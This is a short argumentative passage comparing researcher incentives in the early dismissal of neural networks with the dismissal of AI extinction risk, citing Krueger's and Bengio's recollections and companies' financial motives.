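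The incentives of young researchers are more alike in the two cases. Krueger remembers people fearing for their jobs if they talked about extinction, much as Bengio's students feared that reviewers would reject their papers. If Krueger's memory is accurate, the field probably did too little research on the danger, though that wouldn't show how large the danger is. Companies that sell AI have a financial reason to call it safe, whereas the reviewers of 2000 had no comparable reason to dismiss neural networks.

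The condition about overlapping experts counts against the argument, since Krueger's sceptical labmates came from the group that reviewers had turned away.
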